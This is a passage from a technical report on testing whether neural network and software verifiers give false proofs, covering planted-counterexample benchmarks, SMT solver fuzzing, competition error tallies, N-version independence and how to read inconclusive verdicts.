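To catch smaller bugs, testers need false properties that the tool can almost prove. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make them in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. For a small network, a mixed-integer program can calculate the exact distance at which the predicted label first changes. The property that the label stays the same slightly beyond this distance is then false, but only a small part of the box violates it. With such properties, the team found that a popular verifier gave false proofs because it mishandled requirements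 containing "or", such as the requirement that a counterexample favour any one of several wrong labels. The developers have fixed the bug.

A tester can also check the bounds directly. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values at each step lie inside the bounds it has computed. For the planted bug in the first section, one run at s = 0 would expose the error, because the output of −0.3 lies below the buggy lower bound of 0.2. This check also works on true properties and on those with unknown answers. It can't reveal a lost region, because the bounds on the remaining regions may all be correct.

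### Logic formulas written as networks

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, gets its known answers from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas, 50 that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, each with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables. Each formula became a network with one input per variable, one hidden layer and two outputs.

A formula with two variables, p and q, shows how such an encoding can work. It has four clauses: "p or q", "not-p or not-q", "p or not-q" and "not-p or q". The first two together require p and q to differ, and the last two require them to be equal, so nothing satisfies the formula. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let

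y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p + q − 1) − ReLU(q − p) − ReLU(p − q).

Each ReLU corresponds to one clause. It equals 1 if p and q violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it, so y₁ reaches 1 only when all four clauses hold. But a network's inputs can also be fractions, and at p = q = 0.5 all four ReLUs are zero. The second output rules this out:

y₂ = ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(2q − 1).

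For inputs between 0 and 1, y₂ is zero when both are whole numbers and positive otherwise.

| p | q | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier has to prove that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is true for this formula. If the tester removes the last clause, p = 1 and q = 0 satisfy the formula, and the property becomes false.

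The violations are isolated points at the corners of the input range, which has 2^100 corners in the largest problems, so random fractions would never hit one. The answers are also easy to check because a person can check a satisfying assignment by hand, and a SAT solver can supply a certificate when there is none. But these networks have only one hidden layer and use only ReLU, so a tool could pass every test with a serious bug in its pooling code. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, described earlier, similarly uses known answers to test verifiers of C programs.

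### Known answers in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists SAT ReLU and a 60-problem version of SoundnessBench among the scored benchmarks. The scoring still does not use the known answers, so a false proof on SoundnessBench is not penalised if no entrant finds the planted counterexample. The organisers say, as they did in 2025, that they will explore changing this.

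Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The new tool Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The totals combine false proofs with bad counterexamples, so they don't measure soundness alone.

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it with the AI system Claude Code over about two months, and it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Having none is a good sign, but for most of its 1,947 "verified" answers it means only that no competing tool produced a counterexample. Private tests with known answers would be more informative, especially for code that an AI model wrote and people may not have read closely.

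### The solvers underneath

A wrong "unsatisfiable" from an SMT solver can become a false proof in any verifier that relies on it, so testers also fuzz the solvers with generated formulas. The correct answers for random formulas are unknown, but *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a way to combine two formulas with known answers into a new one whose answer is also known.

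Take "x > 3 and x < 5", which x = 4 satisfies, and "y × y = 4", which y = 2 satisfies. Introduce a new variable z that stands for x + y. Then replace some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x:

x > 3 and z − y < 5 and y × (z − x) = 4.

The values x = 4, y = 2 and z = 6 satisfy the result, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. The solver must handle constraints that link all three variables, which may make it run code that neither original formula reached. A similar construction combines two unsatisfiable formulas into a third. In four months, this method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, 29 of them soundness bugs.

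Mansur and colleagues (2020) mutated existing formulas. Their fuzzer, STORM, recombines pieces of a formula into a new one that is satisfiable by construction. It found 29 critical bugs across the seven solvers they tested. Winterer, Zhang and Su also tried a simpler mutation that replaces one operator with another of the same type, such as "<" with "≥". This can change whether the formula is satisfiable, so their tool, OpFuzz, needs a second solver for comparison. In a year it found 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 184 soundness bugs. In these studies, a soundness bug can be a wrong answer of either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so not all of them would lead to false proofs.

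Such bugs still turn up. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that its team found in the successor to CVC4 while testing their own verifier, NAVe. NAVe checks *zero-knowledge programs*, which let someone prove that a computation is right without revealing the data. The solver reported that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable, and the team reduced the formula by hand to a single equation:

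2a + b = 4.

The equation has many solutions, including a = 2 and b = 0. But the solver treated 2a + b as a two-digit binary number with digits a and b. Such a number can't exceed 3, so the solver concluded that the equation had no solution. This reasoning would have been correct if a and b had to be 0 or 1, but the formula didn't require that. The code checked for this condition, but a few lines too late. In February 2026, cvc5's developers merged a fix that moved six lines of code.

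This bug was in cvc5's code for *finite fields*, in which arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. The leaves of Marabou's proofs that Isac and colleagues rechecked with cvc5 involve ordinary linear arithmetic, so the bug doesn't cast doubt on them. But it shows why a solver's good reputation in one area shouldn't be extended to another.

### Program verifiers

Testers can also generate whole programs. XDsmith, described by Irfan and colleagues in *Testing Dafny* (2022), writes random Dafny programs with claims about their behaviour that are known to be true or false. For example, if a program returns 7 and Dafny accepts a claim that it returns 8, Dafny is unsound. If Dafny rejects a claim that the program returns 7, it has failed to prove something true. XDsmith found 31 confirmed bugs in Dafny's verifier and compilers. It generates only programs without loops or changes to shared memory,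 which leaves much of what makes real programs hard to verify untested.

Fuzzing for crashes is easier than testing for wrong verdicts because the tester doesn't need to know the right verdict. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) fuzzes VerCors, which proves that programs in Java, C and other languages meet their specifications. A fuzzer that did not use the language's grammar found no bugs, since VerCors immediately rejected nearly all its inputs as malformed. Fuzzers that followed the grammar found several, including a failure on C++ names made up only of the letters u and l.

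Crashes found by fuzzing reveal little about whether a verifier accepts false proofs. A crash produces no verdict, so it can't mislead anyone. Nauta and colleagues state that they were not looking for unsoundness, and they switched off the part of the system that does the proving. A user who reads that developers have "fuzzed" a verifier should therefore ask whether the tests had known answers.

### Shrinking a failing case

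A network that triggers a false proof may have thousands of neurons, most of which have nothing to do with the bug. Elsaleh and Katz's DelBugV (2023) shrinks such a case automatically, with a method called *delta debugging*:

1. Simplify the network slightly, for example by merging neurons or replacing a ReLU with a linear function.
2. Run the faulty verifier again.
3. Check that its answer is still wrong, since the change may have altered the correct answer. DelBugV can use a second verifier for this. If the bug is a false proof, running the simplified network on a known counterexample may be enough.
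4. Keep the change if the error persists, and otherwise undo it. Repeat until no change works.

On the false property from the first section, 0.2 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s + 0.5) > 0, the buggy tool computed a lower bound of 0.2. Removing the first ReLU leaves a property that is still false, and the tool still computes 0.2. Replacing the second ReLU with its input then leaves 0.2 − (s + 0.5) > 0, which is also false for most s, but the tool now computes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. This last property has no ReLUs, so the bug can't be in the code that handles them, and the developer can go straight to the code for subtraction.

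Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on four verifiers that had given wrong answers in the 2021 competition, and shrank some of the failing cases by up to 99%. Zhou and colleagues point out that DelBugV only helps once somebody has a failing case, which a benchmark of false properties supplies.

### What 206 clean tests prove

Suppose a verifier wrongly verifies a fraction e of false properties. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gives no false proofs in 206 tests is (1 − e)^206, which falls to 5% when e is 1.44%. A tool that passes all 206 tests therefore has an error rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

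The tests in SoundnessBench are not really independent, because bugs tend to affect particular kinds of network. Marabou 2023 gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in one tanh network and for none of the eight in the other. If each network counts as one test, there are 25 tests, since one of the 26 networks has no hidden counterexamples left. Passing all 25 gives an upper limit of about 11% on a verifier's error rate.

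A verifier may also pass without reaching a verdict on any property. PyRAT neither verified nor falsified any of its 186 false properties, which counts as passing. That is sound behaviour, but a tool that always gave up would have the same record. Testers should therefore report how often the tool reaches a verdict on similar true properties. PyRAT proved 45% of the properties without planted counterexamples on one network design and none on some others.

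The chance that a given "verified" answer is wrong depends not only on e but also on how many of the submitted properties are false. Suppose a tool proves half of the true properties it is given and wrongly verifies 1.5% of the false ones (e = 1.5%). If 100 of 1,000 submitted properties are false, the tool will give about 450 correct "verified" answers and 1.5 wrong ones, so about one in 300 is wrong. If 500 are false, about one in 34 is wrong. The same tool's "verified" answers are therefore less trustworthy early in development, when networks still have many faults.

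These figures apply only to problems drawn in the same way as the tests. SoundnessBench's networks have at most 75 inputs and were trained on random data, and a user's network may have a layer type that none of them contains. The limit also does not cover networks designed to fool the verifier, like those in the section on arithmetic. The best tests for a user are false properties of networks with the same design as the one they will deploy. Zhou and colleagues have published their training code, which can be used to plant counterexamples in such networks.

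### Why a new release needs new tests

Test results apply only to the version of the verifier that was tested. Developers constantly rewrite the code for bounds and splitting to make it faster, and each change can introduce a bug, as happened with ESBMC, or bring back an old one. A new version of an outside solver or numerical library can also introduce a bug, even if the verifier's own code has not changed. Sometimes a verifier still has a bug that has been fixed in a library, because it includes an old copy of that library.

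Developers therefore keep every failing case they find and rerun it after each change, which they call *regression testing*. The equation 2a + b = 4 is now one of cvc5's regression tests. Agate's developer has expanded its tests since the competition to catch a similar mistake.

Regression tests catch the return of known bugs, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate. Once developers have corrected a tool until it passes 206 particular tests, the 1.5% limit no longer applies. A valid estimate needs new counterexamples that the developers have not seen. Old counterexamples may also stop testing the proof code, because a stronger attack could find the planted inputs before that code runs.

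### Qualifying a verifier for aircraft software

In aviation, DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), published by the standards body RTCA, sets rules for when engineers may rely on a tool. It applies when a tool replaces or reduces another step and nobody checks the tool's output. The requirements depend on what an error could do. They are strictest for tools that generate flight code, because these could insert a fault. A verifier can only fail to detect a fault. It needs the second-lowest of five qualification levels if the software is highly critical and engineers use the verifier's verdicts to justify skipping other checks, and the lowest level otherwise.

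At the lowest level, the user writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool must do, on what inputs and in what environment. The user then tests the tool against them, records its exact version and assesses its known bugs. The next level also calls for the developer's own requirements for the tool and tests against them. DO-333, a companion document on formal methods, also requires the user to justify the soundness of the method itself. That justification concerns the theory, so it wouldn't have caught the pooling bug.

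Tests with known answers fit this process well. One operational requirement for a neural network verifier might be that it never reports "verified" for a false property of a network with average pooling, whatever the kernel size and stride. Testing this would require a network whose stride differs from its kernel size, and a hidden counterexample in such a network would have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA. The tester can also use the requirements to decide what to leave out. A verifier for ACAS Xu needs no tests of pooling or vision transformers, but it does need tests of every combination of settings that the engineers will use.

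DO-330 does not set a maximum error rate, so passing 206 tests without an error does not meet any error-rate threshold in the standard. When the tool changes, the user has to analyse the effect of the change and repeat the affected tests, which is hard to keep up with for research tools that change every few weeks. Certificates can avoid this problem because they let engineers qualify the proof checker instead of the verifier.

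## Comparing independent tools

Tests with known answers check a verifier on constructed problems. To check its verdict on a particular network, a user can run a second verifier on the same network and property, even when nobody knows the right answer. This takes little more than computing time. If the two verdicts disagree, something is wrong. Agreement is evidence that the verdict is right, but the evidence is weaker if the two tools are likely to make the same mistake.

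### Settling a disagreement

If one tool reports "verified" and another reports "falsified", the user can settle the disagreement by running the counterexample, preferably on the deployed system's hardware and software. If the input is in the input set C and the output violates the property, the proof does not hold for that system, no matter how many other tools report "verified".

If the system's output on a reported counterexample does not violate the property, the counterexample is invalid. This does not show that the property holds, because it may still fail on another input.

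Two tools can be compared on a problem only if both reach a verdict, and on hard problems the second tool often doesn't. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone's controller. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties, and that no other tool proved any.

### A tolerance of one millionth

In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP published the results under two rules for replaying counterexamples. When replayed on the evaluation machine, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly under the first rule, while the second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table uses figures from the report by Kaulen and colleagues to show how the change affected each tool. An "error" is a result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

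| Tool | Errors, exact replay | Errors, with tolerance | "Verified", exact replay | "Verified", with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |

For every tool, errors rose by exactly as much as accepted "verified" answers fell. SobolBox, for example, gained 382 errors and lost 382 "verified" answers. The number of accepted "falsified" answers did not change for any tool. The extra errors therefore appear to be "verified" answers that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted.

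Some of them may still be correct proofs, because a tolerance can make a true property count as false. The small network from the first section, h(s) = 0.5 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), has a minimum of 0.5, so the property h(s) > 0.4999995 is true. A real counterexample would need h(s) to be at most 0.4999995, but with the tolerance, any input with h(s) up to 0.5000005 counts. That includes s = −1, where h(s) is exactly 0.5. A tool that reported s = −1 would get the points, and a tool with a correct proof would lose 150.

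The organisers tried the tolerance because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. The machines rounded differently, so exact replay could reject a counterexample that was valid on the machine where the tool had found it. Kaulen and colleagues asked for a discussion of how to handle such cases, and suggested research on finding counterexamples that work on all hardware. The choice of rule also affected the ranking, with NNV fifth and nnenum sixth under exact replay and the reverse under the tolerance.

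### The 2026 rule and its results

The 2026 competition set separate rules for when a counterexample earns points for the tool that found it and when it refutes other tools. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and counts against tools that answered "verified". If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against other tools.

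Under this rule, both tools in the example above would score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also rounds its results. An input very close to the boundary may still pass on one machine and fail on another.

Agate had 955 errors, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Most of the errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum came from one benchmark, SafeNLP, which contains 1,080 problems about classifying sentences. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all of these problems, verifying 418 and falsifying 662.

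| Tool | Accepted as verified | Accepted as falsified | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 661 |

These totals do not show what kind of errors NeuralSAT made. It may have "verified" 86 of the 662 false properties, or it may have correctly reported them as false but supplied bad counterexamples. Only the first kind of error would mislead someone who relies on its proofs. The organisers publish every tool's raw answers, so a user considering NeuralSAT can check which kind it made.

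A low error count can also be misleading, especially for SobolBox, which relies on sampling. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the organisers accepted nine of its "verified" answers, although no other tool proved more than eight properties. At least one of the nine therefore earned points without a proof from any tool, although it may be correct. If SobolBox agrees with another tool's proof, that adds about as much support as an attack that failed to find a counterexample.

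### Witnesses and votes in software verification

SV-COMP, the competition for tools that verify ordinary software, makes independent checking part of the score. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe tests on 36,402 verification problems for C programs. Each problem comes with an expected verdict, so the organisers can detect a false proof even if no other tool contradicts it.

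For most kinds of problem, a verifier must also write a *witness*. The witness for a violation describes how the program goes wrong, while the witness for a proof records facts that help to reconstruct it, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. Separate programs called *validators* then try to confirm or refute the witness. A correct proof with a confirmed witness scores two points, and a false proof loses 32.

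The table shows the three best verifiers in the overall C category.

| Verifier | Solved and confirmed, where required | Correct but unconfirmed | False reports of a violation | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |

Wrong answers are rare among the leading tools but more common among the others. On programs with several parallel threads, the new tool iekke came third with 22 false proofs. Some tools also lose many correct answers because of the witness requirement. In the largest category, no validator could confirm 2,456 of ESBMC's correct results, about a quarter of the total.

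Validators also make mistakes. The three best at checking witnesses for proofs each decided more than 50,000 cases. UAutomizer wrongly confirmed 11 witnesses, CPAchecker wrongly confirmed two and wrongly refuted 16, and Goblint made no counted errors. However, most of the witnesses were probably correct, so these figures do not show what share of bad witnesses a validator would catch.

All three validators also compete as verifiers. The rules require confirmation by "some validator" but do not require that validator to come from another team. If a project's verifier and validator share code, a bug in that code could cause the verifier to produce a wrong proof and the validator to confirm it.

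The validity of most witnesses is not known in advance, so the organisers let the validators vote on it. At least two validators must reach a decision, and at least 75% of those that do must agree, so a vote of three to one is enough but two to one is not. If the vote falls short, the organisers leave the case out of the validators' scores. Tool developers can challenge a result. Beyer and Strejček warn that voting makes the error counts for validators not completely objective. If three validators give the same wrong answer because of a shared bug, a fourth that answers correctly loses points.

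Voting makes sense here because a disagreement about whether a proof is convincing can't be settled by a direct check, as replaying a counterexample can settle other disagreements. But someone deciding whether to deploy a system does not have to accept the majority's answer, and has reason to investigate if any tool disagrees. Railway engineers in Gothenburg took the same approach with pairs of programs that controlled signals. If the two programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

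SV-COMP's method does not yet extend to neural networks written in C. These networks normally use arrays and floating-point numbers, and the witness formats do not support proofs about programs in SV-COMP's categories for either.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs side by side and uses the majority's output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair of programs fails together on one input in a million.

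Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set could have filtered out common faults.

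Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had been tested far more thoroughly. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

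Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. Their failures coincided 325 times, compared with about twice if they had been independent.

The faults often came from mistakes about the problem itself. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this false in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

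The experiment had limits, most of which Knight and Leveson discussed. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all addressed the same problem. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

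Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also treats independence as something to measure, since the benefit of extra versions depends on it.

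Measuring how often two tools fail together becomes impractical when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

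Knight and Leveson's tables also suggest that comparing two programs is a very useful way to find bugs. On average, one program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. A comparison with a second program would therefore have exposed at least 98% of the first one's failures. It is still far less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, in which case both programs would have failed on only about 0.4 inputs in a million.

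### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose two proof checkers each wrongly accept 1% of false claims. If their failures are independent, they will both accept 0.01% of false claims (1% of 1%).

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a bug in a common library. Then 0.1% of false claims get past both checkers for that reason alone. Each checker also fails separately on 0.9%, which adds 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly 11 times the figure for independent checkers. In general, if p is each checker's error rate and β is the shared fraction of its errors, the probability that both are wrong is approximately

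βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Shared fraction β | Both wrong if each errs on 1% | Both wrong if each errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.0011% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.050% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

Shared causes of error matter more as the checkers improve. When 10% of each checker's errors have a shared cause, the rate at which all the checkers accept a false claim is 11 times the independent figure for two of the weaker checkers and about 100 times for two of the better ones. For two checkers that each err on 1% of false claims, adding a third with the same shared cause lowers this rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Replacing one of the two with an equally good checker that shares no cause of error with the other would lower it to 0.01%.

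The shared fraction depends on the problem, and nobody knows it for a given pair of neural network verifiers. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, it works out to a little under 2% for an average pair. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on networks with overlapping pooling windows, it was close to 100%, because both tools' false proofs came from the bug in auto_LiRPA.

The calculation also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because it considers only the chance of a random coincidence. The Collatz file got past two checkers with different bugs because someone had included an exploit for each bug.

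### What to ask before calling two tools independent

Because the shared fraction is hard to measure, a user has to look for possible causes of shared errors. The entrants in the 2026 competition provide examples of most of these causes.

| Question | Example from VNN-COMP 2026 | Error a comparison could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do both tools use the same library? | SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does | Wrong bounds for one type of layer |
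| Is one tool a port of the other? | n2v is a Python version of NNV by the same university team | A missing case copied from the original |
| Do both call the same solver? | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all list Gurobi | A wrong "no solution" from the solver |
| Do both read the input with the same parser? | The new version of VNN-LIB comes with ready-made parsers | A misread limit or inequality |
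| Do both start from the same files? | Every entrant receives the same network and specification | A wrong property or a faulty export |

Two tools that share a component are still worth comparing, but errors in that component need another check. If both tools use Gurobi, for instance, a separate program could check a certificate of Gurobi's result with exact arithmetic. Whether the tools share a component can also depend on the problem, since α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for certain benchmarks.

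The first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The second version has a formal grammar and standard parsers in several programming languages. These should prevent many accidental disagreements between tools, but a bug in a standard parser could make every tool that uses it check the same wrong problem. A user can guard against this by running a few simple problems with known answers through a tool that has its own parser.

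More tools can't catch a mistake in the specification, because they will all prove the same wrong statement. To catch it, a second person has to write the property from the original requirement without seeing the first version. Knight and Leveson mention one project that did this, where the team mathematically compared two formal specifications before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, a single author wrote the specification in three languages, which Knight and Leveson considered independence of syntax only. For a neural network, the user can compare two versions of a property by searching for an input and a set of scores that one version accepts and the other rejects.

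Who wrote the tools also matters. Vibecheck and nnenum share two developers, and both use a method called star sets, though Claude Code wrote most or all of Vibecheck. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with this. Different programs by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding, as programs by students at two universities did. The model may also have learned from the source code of the older tool that its program is supposed to check.

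For ACAS Xu, a user could compare α,β-CROWN with PyRAT. In 2026, both settled all 186 problems without errors, verifying 139 and falsifying 47. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions, while PyRAT uses *zonotopes*, geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. PyRAT's developers do not list Gurobi or auto_LiRPA among its components, but PyRAT is closed-source, so an outsider would have to ask them which libraries it uses.

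## What a missing proof shows

Many verification attempts end without a verdict. The eight software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested on neural network code were inconclusive about 86% of the time. An inconclusive result may be evidence that the property is false, but it doesn't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on what kept the tool from finding a proof.

### Six causes and their signs

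| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The property is false | An input violates it when replayed, or someone proves its negation |
| The property is true, but the system's axioms are too weak to prove it | Searches for a proof and for a disproof both fail, and an extra axiom makes a proof possible |
| The method is too coarse | The tool stops with a bound that falls short, and tighter bounds or smaller regions give a proof |
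| Time or memory ran out | The tool reports this, and a larger limit gives a proof |
| The tool does not support an operation | An error appears at once, even for trivial properties of networks with that operation |
| A bug discards valid proofs | The tool fails on easy problems, or succeeds after a harmless rewording or in an older version |

A proof can be missing because the method is too coarse, as in the first section, where the interval bound was −0.5 for a function whose minimum is 0.5. Weak axioms are a concern mainly in proof assistants, as with the consistency statements in Gödel's theorem. They can't explain a missing proof for a linear property of a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, because complete methods exist for such properties.

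The signs are not always reliable. A bug can look exactly like a lack of time, because a program that has discarded the useful steps may keep searching until it reaches the time limit.

### Status codes that separate "no" from "don't know"

Developers of theorem provers have a standard vocabulary for these outcomes, the *SZS Ontology*. It is part of TPTP, a library of test problems for provers, and defines the status codes that provers print in competitions. One group of codes describes what the prover has established about a conjecture and a set of axioms, and the other describes why it has established nothing.

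Suppose the conjecture is "unit 7 has a backup battery".

| Axioms | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone has a backup battery | CounterSatisfiable | Unit 7 might not be a drone |
| The same, and unit 7 is a drone | Theorem | The conjecture follows |
| The same, and unit 7 has no backup battery | ContradictoryAxioms | No situation satisfies all three axioms |

"CounterSatisfiable" means that there is a counterexample, a possible situation in which the axioms hold and the conjecture fails. It does not mean that unit 7 lacks a battery, which would require the stronger status "CounterTheorem", meaning that the conjecture's negation follows from the axioms. "ContradictoryAxioms" means that the axioms are inconsistent, which allows the vacuous proofs described in the second section.

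The codes in the other group include Timeout, MemoryOut, SyntaxError and GaveUp. GaveUp has two more specific forms: Incomplete, when the method cannot settle the problem, and Inappropriate, when the prover cannot process that type of problem. A prover can add a note, for example that it could not convert the formula to the form it needs. No code exists for a bug that discards valid proofs, because a prover with such a bug prints whatever it would print for a hard problem.

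Neural network verifiers usually print only "unknown", "timeout" or "error". Their users have to find the reason in the log or by experiment.

### How much a missing proof changes the odds

Suppose 80 of 100 properties are true, and a tool proves 60% of the true ones and none of the false ones. It proves 48 properties and leaves 52 unproved, of which 32 are true and 20 are false. A missing proof therefore raises the chance that a property is false from 20% to 20/52, or about 38%.

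Now suppose that a bug cuts the proof rate to 10%. The tool leaves 72 true properties unproved, and the chance that an unproved property is false is 20/92, or only 22%. In general, if f is the chance that a property is false before the test and r is the share of true properties that the tool proves, the chance after a missing proof is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r)).

| Share of true properties proved (r) | True but unproved, out of 80 | Chance that an unproved property is false |
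|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 | 96% |
| 90% | 8 | 71% |
| 60% | 32 | 38% |
| 10% | 72 | 22% |
| 0% | 80 | 20% |

If the tool proves nothing, its silence carries no information and the chance stays at 20%.

The calculation assumes that the tool only looks for proofs. Most neural network verifiers also search for counterexamples, so an inconclusive verdict means that both searches failed. Suppose the tool in the first example also finds a violation for 90% of the false properties. It falsifies 18 of the 20, which leaves 32 true properties and two false ones with inconclusive verdicts. The chance that a property with an inconclusive verdict is false is then 2/34, or 6%, which is lower than before the test.

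Thus, if a tool finds counterexamples to false properties more often than it finds proofs of true ones, an inconclusive verdict makes it less likely that the property is false. The tester has to measure both rates on similar problems. The 90% figure would be far too optimistic for properties like those in SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples were hidden so that attacks would miss them.

### Positive controls

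Laboratories check a test by running it on a sample that should give a positive result. If this *positive control* comes out negative, a negative result on a patient's sample can't be trusted. The equivalent for a verifier is a problem that resembles the real one and has a known proof. Running the verifier on a set of such problems gives an estimate of r.

The controls need the same types of layer, a similar size and the same kind of property as the real problem. Users can get them from three sources:

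- They can build networks that are robust by design, as described below.
- They can take properties of similar networks for which another tool has produced a certificate that passed an independent check.
- For a theorem prover, they can take theorems from a library and remove the proofs.

A small set of controls gives only a rough estimate of the tool's proof rate. If the tool proves 12 of 20 controls, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With the 20% prior used above, the chance that the property is false after a missing proof is between 28% and 57%. If the tool proves none of the 20, its rate is probably below 15%, and a missing proof barely changes the odds.

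The control also has to be about as hard to prove as the property being tested. An easy control is useful for confirming that the tool supports every operation in the network, but it overstates how often the tool would prove a hard property. Controls of increasing difficulty show where the tool starts to fail.

### VeriStress-GT

VeriStress-GT, a program that Troxell and colleagues published in May 2026, generates such controls. It has nine methods for building a network that keeps the same label throughout a box of allowed inputs, each with settings that make verification harder without changing the answer. Three of the nine methods show how a network can be robust by design.

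**Constant-on-Box.** The first part of the network turns every input in the box into the same point. If an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the function

t + ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

always equals t, because both ReLU terms are zero. Doing this for each input means that the rest of the network receives a constant. Its output can't change, however many layers it has.

A network with **mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP)** contains pairs of neurons that cannot both be off. For an input s between −1 and 1, a pair might receive s + 0.1 and −s + 0.1. These add up to 0.2, so the larger is always at least 0.1. The correct label's score is calculated by taking the larger value from each pair, then the smallest of those values. Every other label scores 0, so the correct label always leads by at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately allows for the impossible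 case in which both are off, so its lower bound on that lead is 0.

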